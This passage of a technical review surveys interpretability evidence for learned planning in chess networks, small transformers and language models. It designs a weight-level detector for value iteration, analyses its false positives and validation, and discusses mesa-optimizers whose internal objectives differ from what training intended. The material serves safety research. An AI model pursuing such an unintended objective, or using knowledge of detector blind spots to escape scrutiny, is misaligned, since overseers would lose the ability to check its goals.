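Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the player's next two moves, the fifth and seventh in the line. The same attention head mattered for both. Probes found the seventh move's destination only slightly better than chance, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

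The results varied widely with the type of puzzle. The fifth move's destination had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had last moved to, and almost none when the fifth move recaptured on the square the opponent had just moved to. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. Value iteration applies one rule everywhere, so this variation suggests a set of more specialized mechanisms.

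Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two plausible lines. Disturbing the squares that one line used often made the network switch to the other. This behavior is closer to search than looking ahead along one line, but the network might have had a second-best move available without comparing the two lines.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined candidate moves in a newer Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations in which fewer parts, called features, are active at a time, and ranked the features by their effect on each move. The top 100 features for each of the two leading moves overlapped by 7.05% (shared features divided by all features in either set). The overlap was 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move.

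Lin and colleagues interpret the low overlap as a sign that the network reasons about several moves in parallel. But separate rules of thumb for each move would also produce it. The network's output layer scores each move using only its starting and destination squares, which encourages separate computations. The network may not compare the moves until it turns their scores into probabilities.

One of their examples shows that this can differ greatly from a Bellman backup. White can give immediate checkmate by taking a pawn with the queen, but Leela gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detected White's own pawn on g2 raised the mating move's probability to 90.6%. A single exact backup would have found the mate with the pawn on g2.

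Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They fed the activations from each layer of the original network into its output stage to see which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, since the later moves could still be decoded and interventions on them still had an effect.

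The last layers overrode the result in favour of safer play. The line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations away from safety, the network solved 71.7% of them.

Leela also has a second output that estimates the value of a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one the network chose, so trying both moves and comparing the values would have given the right answer. The network's move choice therefore doesn't simply follow its value estimates.

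### Graph search in small transformers

Small transformers trained on graphs are easier to analyze. In 2024, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed one with six layers in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. The network received the edges of a small tree in random order, along with the root and a goal, and learned to write out the path from the root to the goal.

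The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose the root R has children S and T, and T has children U and W, with W as the goal. One layer finds the edge that leads into W and replaces W with its parent T. The next layer replaces T with R, which shows that the path from R starts with T. Each layer climbs only one edge, so the network could run out of layers on a long path. It avoids this by building several pieces of path in parallel at spare tokens and joining them near the end.

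This *backward chaining* works backward from the goal, as value iteration does, but it doesn't compare routes by their values. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so the network never has to choose between two routes and needs no values. Brinkmann and colleagues supported their account with probes and interventions, so their evidence is activation-level, though unusually detailed.

Abulhair Saparov and colleagues studied more general graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Perform Search*, also from 2024. Their trained networks store, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it. In each layer, a node merges its set with the sets of nodes it can already reach. If each square of the corridor can lead only to the right, A's set grows like this:

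| Merges | Squares A is known to reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | B |
| 1 | B, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, E |

Each merge doubles the reach, while value iteration needs four sweeps to carry a reward from E to A. Seven merges would span 128 moves, so a transformer could cover one of HRM's 110-move routes in far fewer than 48 layers. However, nobody has shown that HRM does this.

Merging reachable sets is a fast form of flooding without a step counter, so it shows which first steps can lead to the goal but not which route is shorter. Saparov and colleagues identified this algorithm by tracing the computation on many inputs, so this evidence also comes from activations. They also found that training became harder as graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not solve the problem.

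### Temporal-difference learning in context

Value iteration needs to know where every action leads. *Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, estimates values from experience instead. After a move from state *s* to state *s'* with reward *r*, it updates one number:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The part in brackets is the *TD error*, the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. This basic version has no maximum over actions, so it estimates the value of whatever policy the agent is following. A variant called Q-learning restores the maximum.

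If an agent walks the corridor from A to E repeatedly, with α at 0.5, the values develop as follows:

| After walk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |

The values spread backwards one square per walk. They approach those of value iteration because this agent happens to follow the best policy. Unlike in value iteration, each square's value needs many corrections after the spread first reaches that square.

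A transformer can do this kind of learning *in context*, from examples in its input, while its weights stay fixed. In *Transformers Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jiuqi Wang and colleagues gave a small transformer a list of observed moves and rewards and asked for the value of a state. They constructed weights that make each layer perform one TD update using all the listed moves. They then trained a network on many randomly generated problems, and its weight matrices closely matched the constructed ones.

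This evidence comes from the weights and is the nearest counterpart in transformers to the graph networks that learned Bellman-Ford. The conditions were similarly favourable. The network used a simplified attention without the exponential, and it was trained to estimate values by a method that was itself a form of TD learning. The network also evaluates a policy without choosing between actions, so its weights contain no maximum operation to find.

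In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Can Demircan and colleagues looked for the same kind of learning in an ordinary language model, Llama 3 70B. The model played simple decision games described in text, with the history of moves and rewards in its input. Some of its internal features tracked TD errors and the values of actions, and disabling them made its choices worse. This is causal evidence from activations, but it doesn't show how the weights compute the errors, or that the model uses them outside such games.

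### Planning the end of a line

Language models write one token at a time, but they can prepare for later ones. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit".

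When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they injected a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". The model had selected the final word early and then written a line that led to it. It also represented more than one candidate word, which is part of what internal search requires. But these experiments don't show the model estimating how well each candidate would turn out, and nothing in them resembles values spreading backwards over a series of states.

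Other models don't always plan in this way. Jatin Nainani and colleagues, in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), tested Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, on the same kind of poem and found that it improvised the rhyme when it reached the rhyming word. On short programming problems, it planned some tokens and improvised others, even within one answer, so a fixed planning horizon describes it poorly.

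Finding a future word in a language model's activations is not enough to establish planning. Jenner and colleagues make this point about 2023 work by Koyena Pal and colleagues, who could partly decode future tokens from activations but did not focus on whether that information affected the current token. Lindsey and colleagues' interventions provide this causal evidence for rhymes, though it still comes from activations on chosen prompts.

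### Search written out in text

A language model can also search by writing out the steps. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), models had to solve mazes from pictures, without code or other tools. All of them first turned the picture into a text grid and then traced paths through it step by step, simulating breadth-first search in words. The evidence is behavioural and comes mainly from the models' written output.

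The method is slow because every step uses tokens. On the hardest 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort got 4 out of 10 right. On the longest routes it ran out of tokens and answered that the goal was unreachable. But some of the work can happen without writing. GPT-5.4 took 2.6 seconds to report correctly that one maze had no route, with no written reasoning.

In such a search, the text contains the list of visited squares, and each pass through the network only has to read it and add the next entry, so no single pass contains the whole search. The weights might contain a rule for finding an open neighbour and a tendency to follow written procedures, but no Bellman backup. Fully explaining one pass would show how the model extends the list, but the order of the search and its stopping point would be visible only in the transcript.

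Tools move the search further from the weights. An agent that can run code could write a ten-line value iteration program, give it a map and follow the route it returns. The program would then perform the backups, and the agent's weights would contain only the ability to write the program.

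## How a weight-level detector would work and how it could fail

A weight-level detector can only find value iteration that runs inside the network, so it should report nothing for an agent that searches only in written text or by running a program. To detect value iteration, it would have to find five things together: weights that link each state to the states its actions lead to, a competition that keeps the best option, repetition, a source at the goal or reward, and a causal effect on the agent's moves. All five also occur in networks that do something else.

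### The five parts of the test

Local transition weights make each state's number depend on the numbers of states one action away. In the corridor from A to E, they are the two shift kernels, which copy numbers from the left and the right. A detector should look for such weights for every action, with the same multiplier for each, and no strong weights between states that no action connects. These weights alone would not establish value iteration, because flooding, diffusion and dead-end filling use similar ones, and ordinary image classifiers have small lopsided kernels that detect edges. A detector that expects ideal kernels could also miss real planners. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most extension kernels in the Sokoban network differ from the idealized shape, usually because they are displaced or cover an extra square or two.

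The competition should return the largest of its inputs, and the surest check is to try the numbers. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, did this for a shortest-path network whose weights a language model had written from a description of the task. For each node the network stores a *closeness*, which is 4,096 at the source and falls by the length of each edge. Its update takes a node's own closeness *c* and the best offer *m* from its neighbours, and computes

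$$\text{ReLU}(c) + \text{ReLU}(m - c)$$

They ran this on all 17 million pairs of whole numbers that can occur, and it always returned the larger number. If every closeness is correct after one round, taking the correct maximum makes every closeness correct after the next. The check therefore proves that, given enough rounds, the network finds every distance up to 4,096 on graphs of any size with whole-number edge lengths from 1 to 5. Beyond 4,096, it fails without any sign of an error. On a path whose edges all have length 5, the first wrong answer comes at the 820th step, where the distance first exceeds 4,096.

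A trained network won't return exact maxima, so a detector has to accept approximate ones, which means it also accepts other mechanisms. Image classifiers often contain layers that take the maximum of a small patch. The Sokoban network's winner-takes-all competition also picks the strongest option, but it erases the others instead of keeping their values.

Repetition is almost no evidence of value iteration in a recurrent network, because the architecture applies the same weights at every step. DT-Net and the other iterative maze solvers repeat the same update whatever they compute. The detector therefore has to show that the update's output returns to its input in the same form, so that a value computed in one pass serves as a neighbour's value in the next. In a feed-forward network, the same update has to appear in many successive layers, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

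The meaning of the propagated values depends on where they start. For example, a robot could use correct Bellman-Ford updates to map the distance to the nearest obstacle, and use that map only to avoid collisions. To rule out such cases, a detector would have to trace the weights from the value channels back to the input and confirm that the values spread from goals or rewards. This is possible in the Sokoban network because its merged kernels respond to targets in the image. Other sources may not be visible in the input. Mini and colleagues' maze agent tended to go to the top right corner even though no object marked a goal there, and a detector that looked only for objects would miss a source like that.

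A causal test has to be quantitative. A change in the agent's behaviour after an edit is weak evidence of value iteration, since even random edits redirected Bush and colleagues' agent about 30% of the time in most of their tests. If the network runs value iteration, raising one state's value by a known amount should raise its neighbours' values by a predictable amount, and should change the agent's move exactly when it changes the ranking of the agent's options.

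### A near reward and a far one

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with an exit three moves to its left that gives a reward of 1, and another six moves to its right that gives a reward of 2. With a discount of 0.9, the near exit is worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the far one 0.9⁵ × 2 ≈ 1.18. Value iteration gives the agent's square a value of 0.81 in the third sweep and 1.18 in the sixth, so the agent goes right. A flood from both exits reaches the agent from the left first, so the agent goes left. Under diffusion the agent also goes left, because the averaged values settle at 0.46 for a step left and 0.34 for a step right.

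The sixth sweep also shows how to recognize the maximum. At that point the agent's left neighbour holds 0.9 and its right neighbour 1.31. Raising the left neighbour by 0.1 leaves the agent's new value at 1.18, but raising the right neighbour by 0.1 increases it by 0.09. Under averaging, either change would increase it by 0.045. A researcher who has identified the value channels can calculate these responses from the weights without running the agent.

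A single layout can mislead. If the agent's discount were below about 0.79, value iteration would choose the near exit too. A better experiment varies the far reward until the agent switches, for several distances:

| Extra moves to the far exit | Far reward needed, if the near one pays 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.37 |
| 6 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 2.58 |

When exits are the only source of reward, the discount alone determines the whole column, and that discount should match the multiplier in the transition weights. A match would be hard to explain as coincidence. A rule of thumb such as "take the bigger reward unless it is more than eight moves away" would produce a sudden jump instead of a smooth curve.

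Behaviour alone still can't show that an agent uses value iteration. An agent that listed every route and scored each one would switch at the same points, and only the revision from 0.81 to 1.18 inside the network would distinguish value iteration from that method. Many agents have also never seen rewards of different sizes. Every target in Sokoban gives the same reward, so a researcher would have to simulate a larger one by amplifying the channel that marks one target. If the agent then behaved oddly, the cause might be an activation larger than any it met in training.

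### One algorithm in many arrangements

A network with 32 channels can order them in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways without changing what it computes. It may also be able to multiply a channel by a constant, flip its sign or shift it by one grid square, provided that the weights on either side compensate. The Sokoban network does the last two. Searching for particular numbers in particular places therefore won't work, as the product condition for the small Bellman-Ford network already showed.

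The same idea works for kernels if the researcher follows a loop of connections. Suppose channel *i* is scaled by *s*ᵢ and displaced by *t*ᵢ. The kernel from channel *i* to channel *j* then changes by a factor of *s*ⱼ/*s*ᵢ and moves by *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ. Around a loop that returns to its starting channel, the factors cancel and the displacements add to zero, so the loop's total multiplier and total movement are the same in every arrangement. In value iteration, each action should have a loop from the value channel through its action channel and back that moves a value by one square and multiplies it by the same discount. In the Sokoban network, the multiplier would be stronger for going straight than for turning. The method works only as far as the nonlinear functions along the loop allow the rescaling, which a sigmoid, for instance, does not.

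Disguise alone may not be a serious obstacle in small networks. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) gave a language model the 1,218 weights of recurrent networks that play repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked for the program each one implements. Crayton disguised some of the networks by reordering, rescaling and padding their hidden units. On the six programs tested in every form, the model recovered the program in 18 of 18 replies for disguised networks, 16 of 18 for undisguised ones, and 18 of 18 for networks trained by gradient descent.

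Summary statistics did much worse. Counting active hidden units gave the number of states in the program, but a fingerprint of 22 statistics could not distinguish two different strategies of the same size from each other, or either of them from shuffled weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) cites earlier work that used weight statistics to predict networks' accuracy almost perfectly, so a network's accuracy is apparently much easier to infer from such statistics than its algorithm.

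Crayton's networks also show why optimal behaviour is weak evidence of what a network computes. In the writing task, the evaluator used value iteration to find the best strategy against a mixture of opponents, and that strategy could then be compiled into a network as a small state machine. The network would play exactly the strategy that value iteration found, but it would only look up each move, so a detector that flagged it would be giving a false positive.

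An unknown state layout is harder for a detector to handle than a disguised one. Fully connected networks and transformers don't tie numbers to squares as convolutional networks do, and their states may not be places. A chess network might assign values to plans such as "attack on the kingside", and then nobody would know which transitions to look for.

Networks also often pack several features into the same neurons, which is called *superposition*, so one weight can contribute to both a Bellman backup and wall recognition. Finally, if each sweep runs in a different layer, as in Tamar and colleagues' untied networks, there is no loop to find. The detector would have to match each layer's channels to the next layer's before it could identify the layers as repeats of the same computation.

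### Several algorithms for one network

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms, so finding value iteration in one maze solver is weak evidence that another uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. Some networks placed each number at an angle on a circle and added the angles. Others averaged the two points on the circle and used the direction of the midpoint, which is halfway between theirs. Both methods give correct answers, but they differ internally because the midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Architecture and training settings affected which method a network learned.

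In that case each network at least had an identifiable method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual standards of evidence may not single one out. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. When they listed every possible explanation, they found 85 circuits that reproduced the answers perfectly, and each could be read as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' variables and groups of neurons, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

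XOR has only four possible inputs, so unusually many rival explanations can fit a network that computes it. A match across thousands of varied mazes would rule out far more of them. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several tasks at once. But more mazes of the same kind don't help when two algorithms agree on all of them, as Bellman-Ford and a flood with a step counter do when every move has the same length. A detector that only checks whether value iteration fits will therefore produce too many false positives. A detector should also fit flooding, diffusion and dead-end filling to the same network with equal effort, and report value iteration only if it fits clearly better.

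The decoder that translates activations into an algorithm's variables can also cause false alarms, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The standard test is an *interchange intervention*. Here, a researcher would copy the part of the state that supposedly holds C's value from a run on one maze into a run on another, then check whether the output changes as it would under value iteration. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible decoder can make any network pass this test for any algorithm. In one experiment, their decoders reached 100% on a language task with language models that still had their random starting weights. An untrained network's activations still carry information about the input, and a powerful decoder can do the rest of the computation itself.

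Reading the update rule from the weights avoids only some of this trouble, because researchers have so far labelled the channels from activations first. The remedy is to restrict the translation in advance, for example to reordering, rescaling, flipping and shifting single channels, so that an untrained network would have little chance of passing. This would also cause more misses, since a network that spread each value over ten channels would fail too. Sutter and colleagues show that causal tests alone give no principled way to choose between these errors. They also found that the decoder needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so a detector could report how complex a translation it needed for the trained network and for an untrained copy.

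### Earlier attempts

In an early attempt to detect planning, researchers looked for representations of future states inside networks. They hypothesized that a planning network stores possible future states in the same format as the current one, so a decoder trained to reconstruct the current state should also reconstruct the future ones. They first tried this on networks that predicted the number of live cells after a few steps of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. The decoded grids correlated with the true intermediate grids at 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the set-up. On an AlphaZero-style chess network, the decoder mostly produced the current board with pieces added or removed at random.

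The researchers pointed out that the chess network might not search, or might plan in more abstract terms than whole board positions. The method also seems poorly suited to value iteration, which stores a number for every state at once instead of holding one imagined state at a time. It did succeed on the Game of Life network, but that network simulates the future without choosing anything, and a detector that responds to simulation would wrongly flag every network that only predicts.

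Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for values directly. They trained agents to play Pong against each other, each with a policy network that chose moves and a value network that estimated the expected result. They wanted a probe that could find the value without any labels, and used the fact that one player's gain is the other's loss. If *f* is the probe's output, *s* is the game from one side and *s'* is the same moment from the other, the two outputs should cancel. Training minimized

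$$\big(f(s)+f(s')\big)^2 + \alpha\Big[\big(1-|f(s)|\big)^2 + \big(1-|f(s')|\big)^2\Big]$$

where the second part, weighted by α, stops the probe from always answering zero.

The probe found the value in late layers of the value network. In the policy network, it instead found which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching. Both features satisfy the formula because they also reverse when the players swap sides. Only a probe trained with labels recovered the value from the policy network. A signature could fail in the same way, by matching something simpler that has the same formal property. Dumas and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of their probes, and they describe the work as an initial exploration.

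In 2026 general-purpose language models became able to read weights directly, which offers another way to look for value iteration. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked two models to translate a Breakout-playing network into ordinary code without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But GPT-6 Astra had written that network's weights itself, and only about 4% of them were nonzero.

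Trained networks were harder. Goworek and colleagues trained policies on three games of their own, and Astra reliably identified where objects appeared on the board, which a human can also see in a heatmap of the first layer. It mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole in Whac-A-Mole. A value iteration detector needs the rules rather than the layout, because the transition weights encode what actions do. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) makes a similar distinction in explaining how Claude identified Atari games. Claude used the weights to find which inputs mattered, but named the game by recalling what those inputs mean.

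*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) measured the gap on a larger scale. Astra could write analysis programs and run each network at most 50 times. It passed all 448 instances in which the weights alone determined the answer, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Its mistakes included treating nonlinear networks as linear and assuming that similar weights meant equivalent behaviour, either of which would spoil a search for a maximum. Newer models did much better on a small subset of the hardest tasks. None of these studies tested whether a model could find value iteration, though this would be easy to test on existing networks.

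### Routes to larger networks

The Sokoban network has 96 channels, few enough to label by hand. Labeling a larger network requires separating its overlapping features first. Researchers have tried to do this by decomposing trained weights and by training networks to have simpler weights from the start.

*Parameter decomposition* takes the first approach. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that required too much compute for all but very small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the compute required and made the method more reliable, though still mainly on toy models with known mechanisms. The current method, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes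 to another. Training looks for pieces such that any given input needs only a few, and removing any combination of the others leaves the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Researchers decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters and found pieces with recognizable roles, many of them spread over several attention heads. They also edited one piece by hand and changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended. This is progress on superposition. The removal test guards against an explanation that merely memorizes each input, but only partly, since the measured disturbance to the output rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 40.2 after 320.

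Two of the method's gaps especially matter for value iteration. First, it groups pieces into larger mechanisms only if they are active at the same position in the text. A Bellman backup reads from one position and writes to another, so its two halves could end up in separate mechanisms. Second, the method describes the linear weights much better than the nonlinear functions between them, where the maximum is computed. Decomposing a network only on maze inputs would take less compute than decomposing all of it, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest such restricted decompositions as future work.

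Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, took the second approach and trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same training loss. One circuit for closing quotation marks needed nine connections. Its main components had only 41 connections in total, so the researchers were optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without examples of the task. They were much less hopeful about a circuit for counting nested brackets, whose components had hundreds of connections.

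The bracket circuit is a good example of what a detector should deliver. The circuit averages over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute its count and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated part of the work of interpreting weights. A language model wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, and the rule counted only if it held on new text. The rules held for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most weights failed this test, and a rule that passes still doesn't explain what the weight computes.

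Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never reach the frontier. They propose training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate between their activations, and in early experiments they steered the ordinary model through the sparse one. A detector could then examine the sparse model, but its findings would apply to the ordinary model only as far as the bridges are accurate. For small grid agents the extra computation matters little, and sparsity has already exposed the ten-connection Bellman-Ford circuit. Training a sparse Sokoban agent looks like a more promising next step than scanning a frontier model.

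### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose 1% of the networks a detector scans run value iteration, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Among 10,000 networks, the detector would correctly flag 90 of the 100 that run value iteration and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged networks, or about 15%, would run value iteration.

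The absence of an alarm would be much more informative. The detector would clear 9,415 networks, ten of them wrongly. To make half the alarms correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. Running a second test with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 77%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a flood that causes a false alarm in one test for spreading values is likely to cause one in another.

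How often an alarm is correct depends as much on the share of networks that plan as on the detector. If 30% of recurrent agents trained on grid puzzles ran value iteration, a detector with the same error rates would be right in 89% of its alarms. The detector is therefore most useful when there are already other reasons to suspect planning, such as an agent's improvement with extra thinking time.

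Scanning the parts of a single network has the same problem. The Sokoban network has 24,576 kernels between its memory channels. If one kernel in a hundred looked like a shift kernel by chance, a scan would find about 246 of them in a network of that size, even if it did no planning. Requiring complete loops, a maximum and a source at the goal would remove most of these false matches, so a detector needs to check for all five parts together.

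### A validation set

Real error rates require networks whose algorithms are already known. The set could look like this:

| Group | Examples | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Known positives | Trained value iteration networks; graph networks that learned Bellman-Ford; the certified shortest-path network | Yes |
| Disguised positives | The same networks with channels reordered, rescaled, flipped or shifted | Yes |
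| Wave-like negatives | Floods, diffusion, hand-written dead-end filling, DT-Net | No |
| Damaged copies | Positives with shuffled weights, or with one weight changed so that the maximum fails | No |
| Training checkpoints | Copies saved from the random start to the end of training | No at first, yes once the algorithm has formed |

Counting Bellman-Ford as a positive is a choice, and a stricter detector would have to separate it from value iteration with the two-reward test.

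Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified both the shortest-path network and a maze network that spreads a one-bit "reached" mark and counts steps, which makes the two useful to compare. Checking 80 local situations was enough to prove the maze network correct on grids of every size. The two networks look alike in their behaviour, but only the shortest-path network compares competing distances. The researchers also made damaged copies of their written networks by changing single weights. Of the 567 copies that no longer gave exact answers, 42 passed tests on 20,000 random inputs, so behaviour alone would not reliably label these copies.

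Networks with written rather than trained weights take little effort to produce in large numbers, but if they were the positive examples, a detector could score perfectly just by telling written weights from trained ones. Goworek and colleagues found that a typical nonzero weight in the Breakout network Astra wrote was about 10, and the largest was 1,000. In a network trained by reward, nearly every weight was in use and the typical size was 0.08. Most of the positive examples should therefore be trained networks, and whole architectures should be held out for the final test, not just new training runs of familiar ones.

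The checkpoints test whether the detector's output tracks the algorithm or only the network's performance. For instance, a detector tuned to He and colleagues' final ten-connection circuit might miss the 73-connection version from earlier in training. Untrained copies are just as important, because Sutter and colleagues' decoders easily matched untrained networks to algorithms.

The set needs many examples, especially negatives. If a detector raised no false alarms on 30 negatives, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.9% would take about 330 negatives with no false alarms. The negatives must also be varied, because 330 copies of the same flood amount to little more than one example.

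Nobody appears to have run such a validation for value iteration. Crayton's study has much the same design, with plain, disguised, trained and shuffled networks, but it concerns strategies in repeated games. The nearest result for planners comes from Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four more Sokoban networks from different random starts. They labelled the channels automatically, by how well each one predicted later moves, and found plan extension kernels in all four networks. This suggests that at least part of the procedure can run without a person inspecting every channel. But the researchers expected to find the pattern in all four, so the result can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate.

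## What finding value iteration would say about a system's goals

Even a detector that never made a mistake would report only that a network runs a particular algorithm. To draw conclusions about safety from that report, a researcher needs a longer argument with four premises:

1. Serious harm can come from a system that internally optimizes for an objective its developers did not intend.
2. A system that optimizes in this way has the structure of dynamic programming in its weights.
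3. Researchers can find that structure.
4. Finding it shows them what the objective is.

Internal optimization can plausibly lead to harm, though harm can arise in other ways too. Researchers have found the structure of value iteration in small networks, but nobody has measured a detector's error rates. The claims that optimization leaves this particular structure, and that the structure shows the system's objective, are weaker, and they get weaker as systems become more capable.

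### What counts as a mesa-optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimizer*. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for ones that perform well. A trained network that is also an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer.

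A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it does no searching. Its designer did the searching. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends on what happens inside it, not on how it behaves.

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that training rewards the *base objective*, and the one that the network's own search uses the *mesa-objective*. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training. The two can differ. For example, if an agent is rewarded for reaching doors and every door in its training mazes is red, it may learn to search for red things and ignore a blue door.

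Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, the objective a system appears from the outside to pursue. Even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They assume that a system that searches will have a more coherent objective than this, but acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Whether value iteration is a search

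Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible plans. Value iteration is a planning algorithm, but it never writes out a plan. On a 10×10 grid with four possible moves, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. A program that listed and scored them all would clearly be searching. Value iteration finds an equally good sequence with 20 sweeps over 100 squares and four moves, or 8,000 small calculations. It needs so few because each stored value accounts for the best way to continue from its square.

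*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) argues that a search need not list its candidates. It suggests measuring optimization by how far a process narrows the possibilities. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates counts as N bits, so picking one of a trillion sequences is about 40 bits. Value iteration does a lot of optimization by that measure, but narrowing alone can't be the whole definition. NicholasKees and janus point out that an image classifier also reduces a huge range of possible images to a single label, and this doesn't seem to be the kind of optimization that worries people.

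Unlike a typical classifier, value iteration has a separate record of the rewards and compares actions by the rewards they lead to. If someone changes the rewards, the same weights produce a different plan. This seems enough to meet the 2019 definition.

A network that only looks up stored results of value iteration would not count as searching internally. Something else did the searching, just as a designer did the searching that produced the bottle cap.

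*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the definition covers only one of two kinds of optimization. *Selection* tries out options, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. *Control* gets a single attempt, in which every decision counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, steers by what it senses but follows only one path. Even if it predicted where its target was going and calculated its course from a formula, it would not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, because it never compares alternatives.

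Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program gets one attempt at each game, but it examines many possible moves before choosing each one. Similarly, an agent that runs value iteration takes a single route but chooses each step by comparing values. Demski's typical selection process constructs and tests complete options, which value iteration doesn't do. But Demski also counts game-tree search as selection, and game-tree search evaluates a move by the best moves that could follow it, much as a Bellman backup does.

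### Whether the Sokoban agent is one

Taufeeque and colleagues say that their Sokoban network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and they point to its internal planning and what they call its learned value function. They know of an earlier candidate, a 2023 argument that transformers perform a kind of regression on the examples in their input, but they don't consider that agentic.

Their description of a mesa-optimizer, an AI that learns to pursue goals by internal reasoning, is looser than the 2019 definition. The network fits their description well because it works out routes for the boxes and then follows them. The 2019 definition requires an objective by which the system scores its options, which is a weaker match for this network. Its path activations leave out the step penalty and can favour a longer route that connects first.

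In their conference slides, Taufeeque and colleagues say their research aims to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They have made more progress on identifying the goal than the dispute over definitions might suggest. The network's routes grow from boxes and targets, so it evidently plans to bring the boxes to the targets. But all the targets in training looked alike, so its goal could equally be to push boxes onto squares of a certain colour. Taufeeque and colleagues found differences between the network's values and the training reward, but call them benign. The network is therefore a good example of learned planning, but not of a learned goal going wrong.

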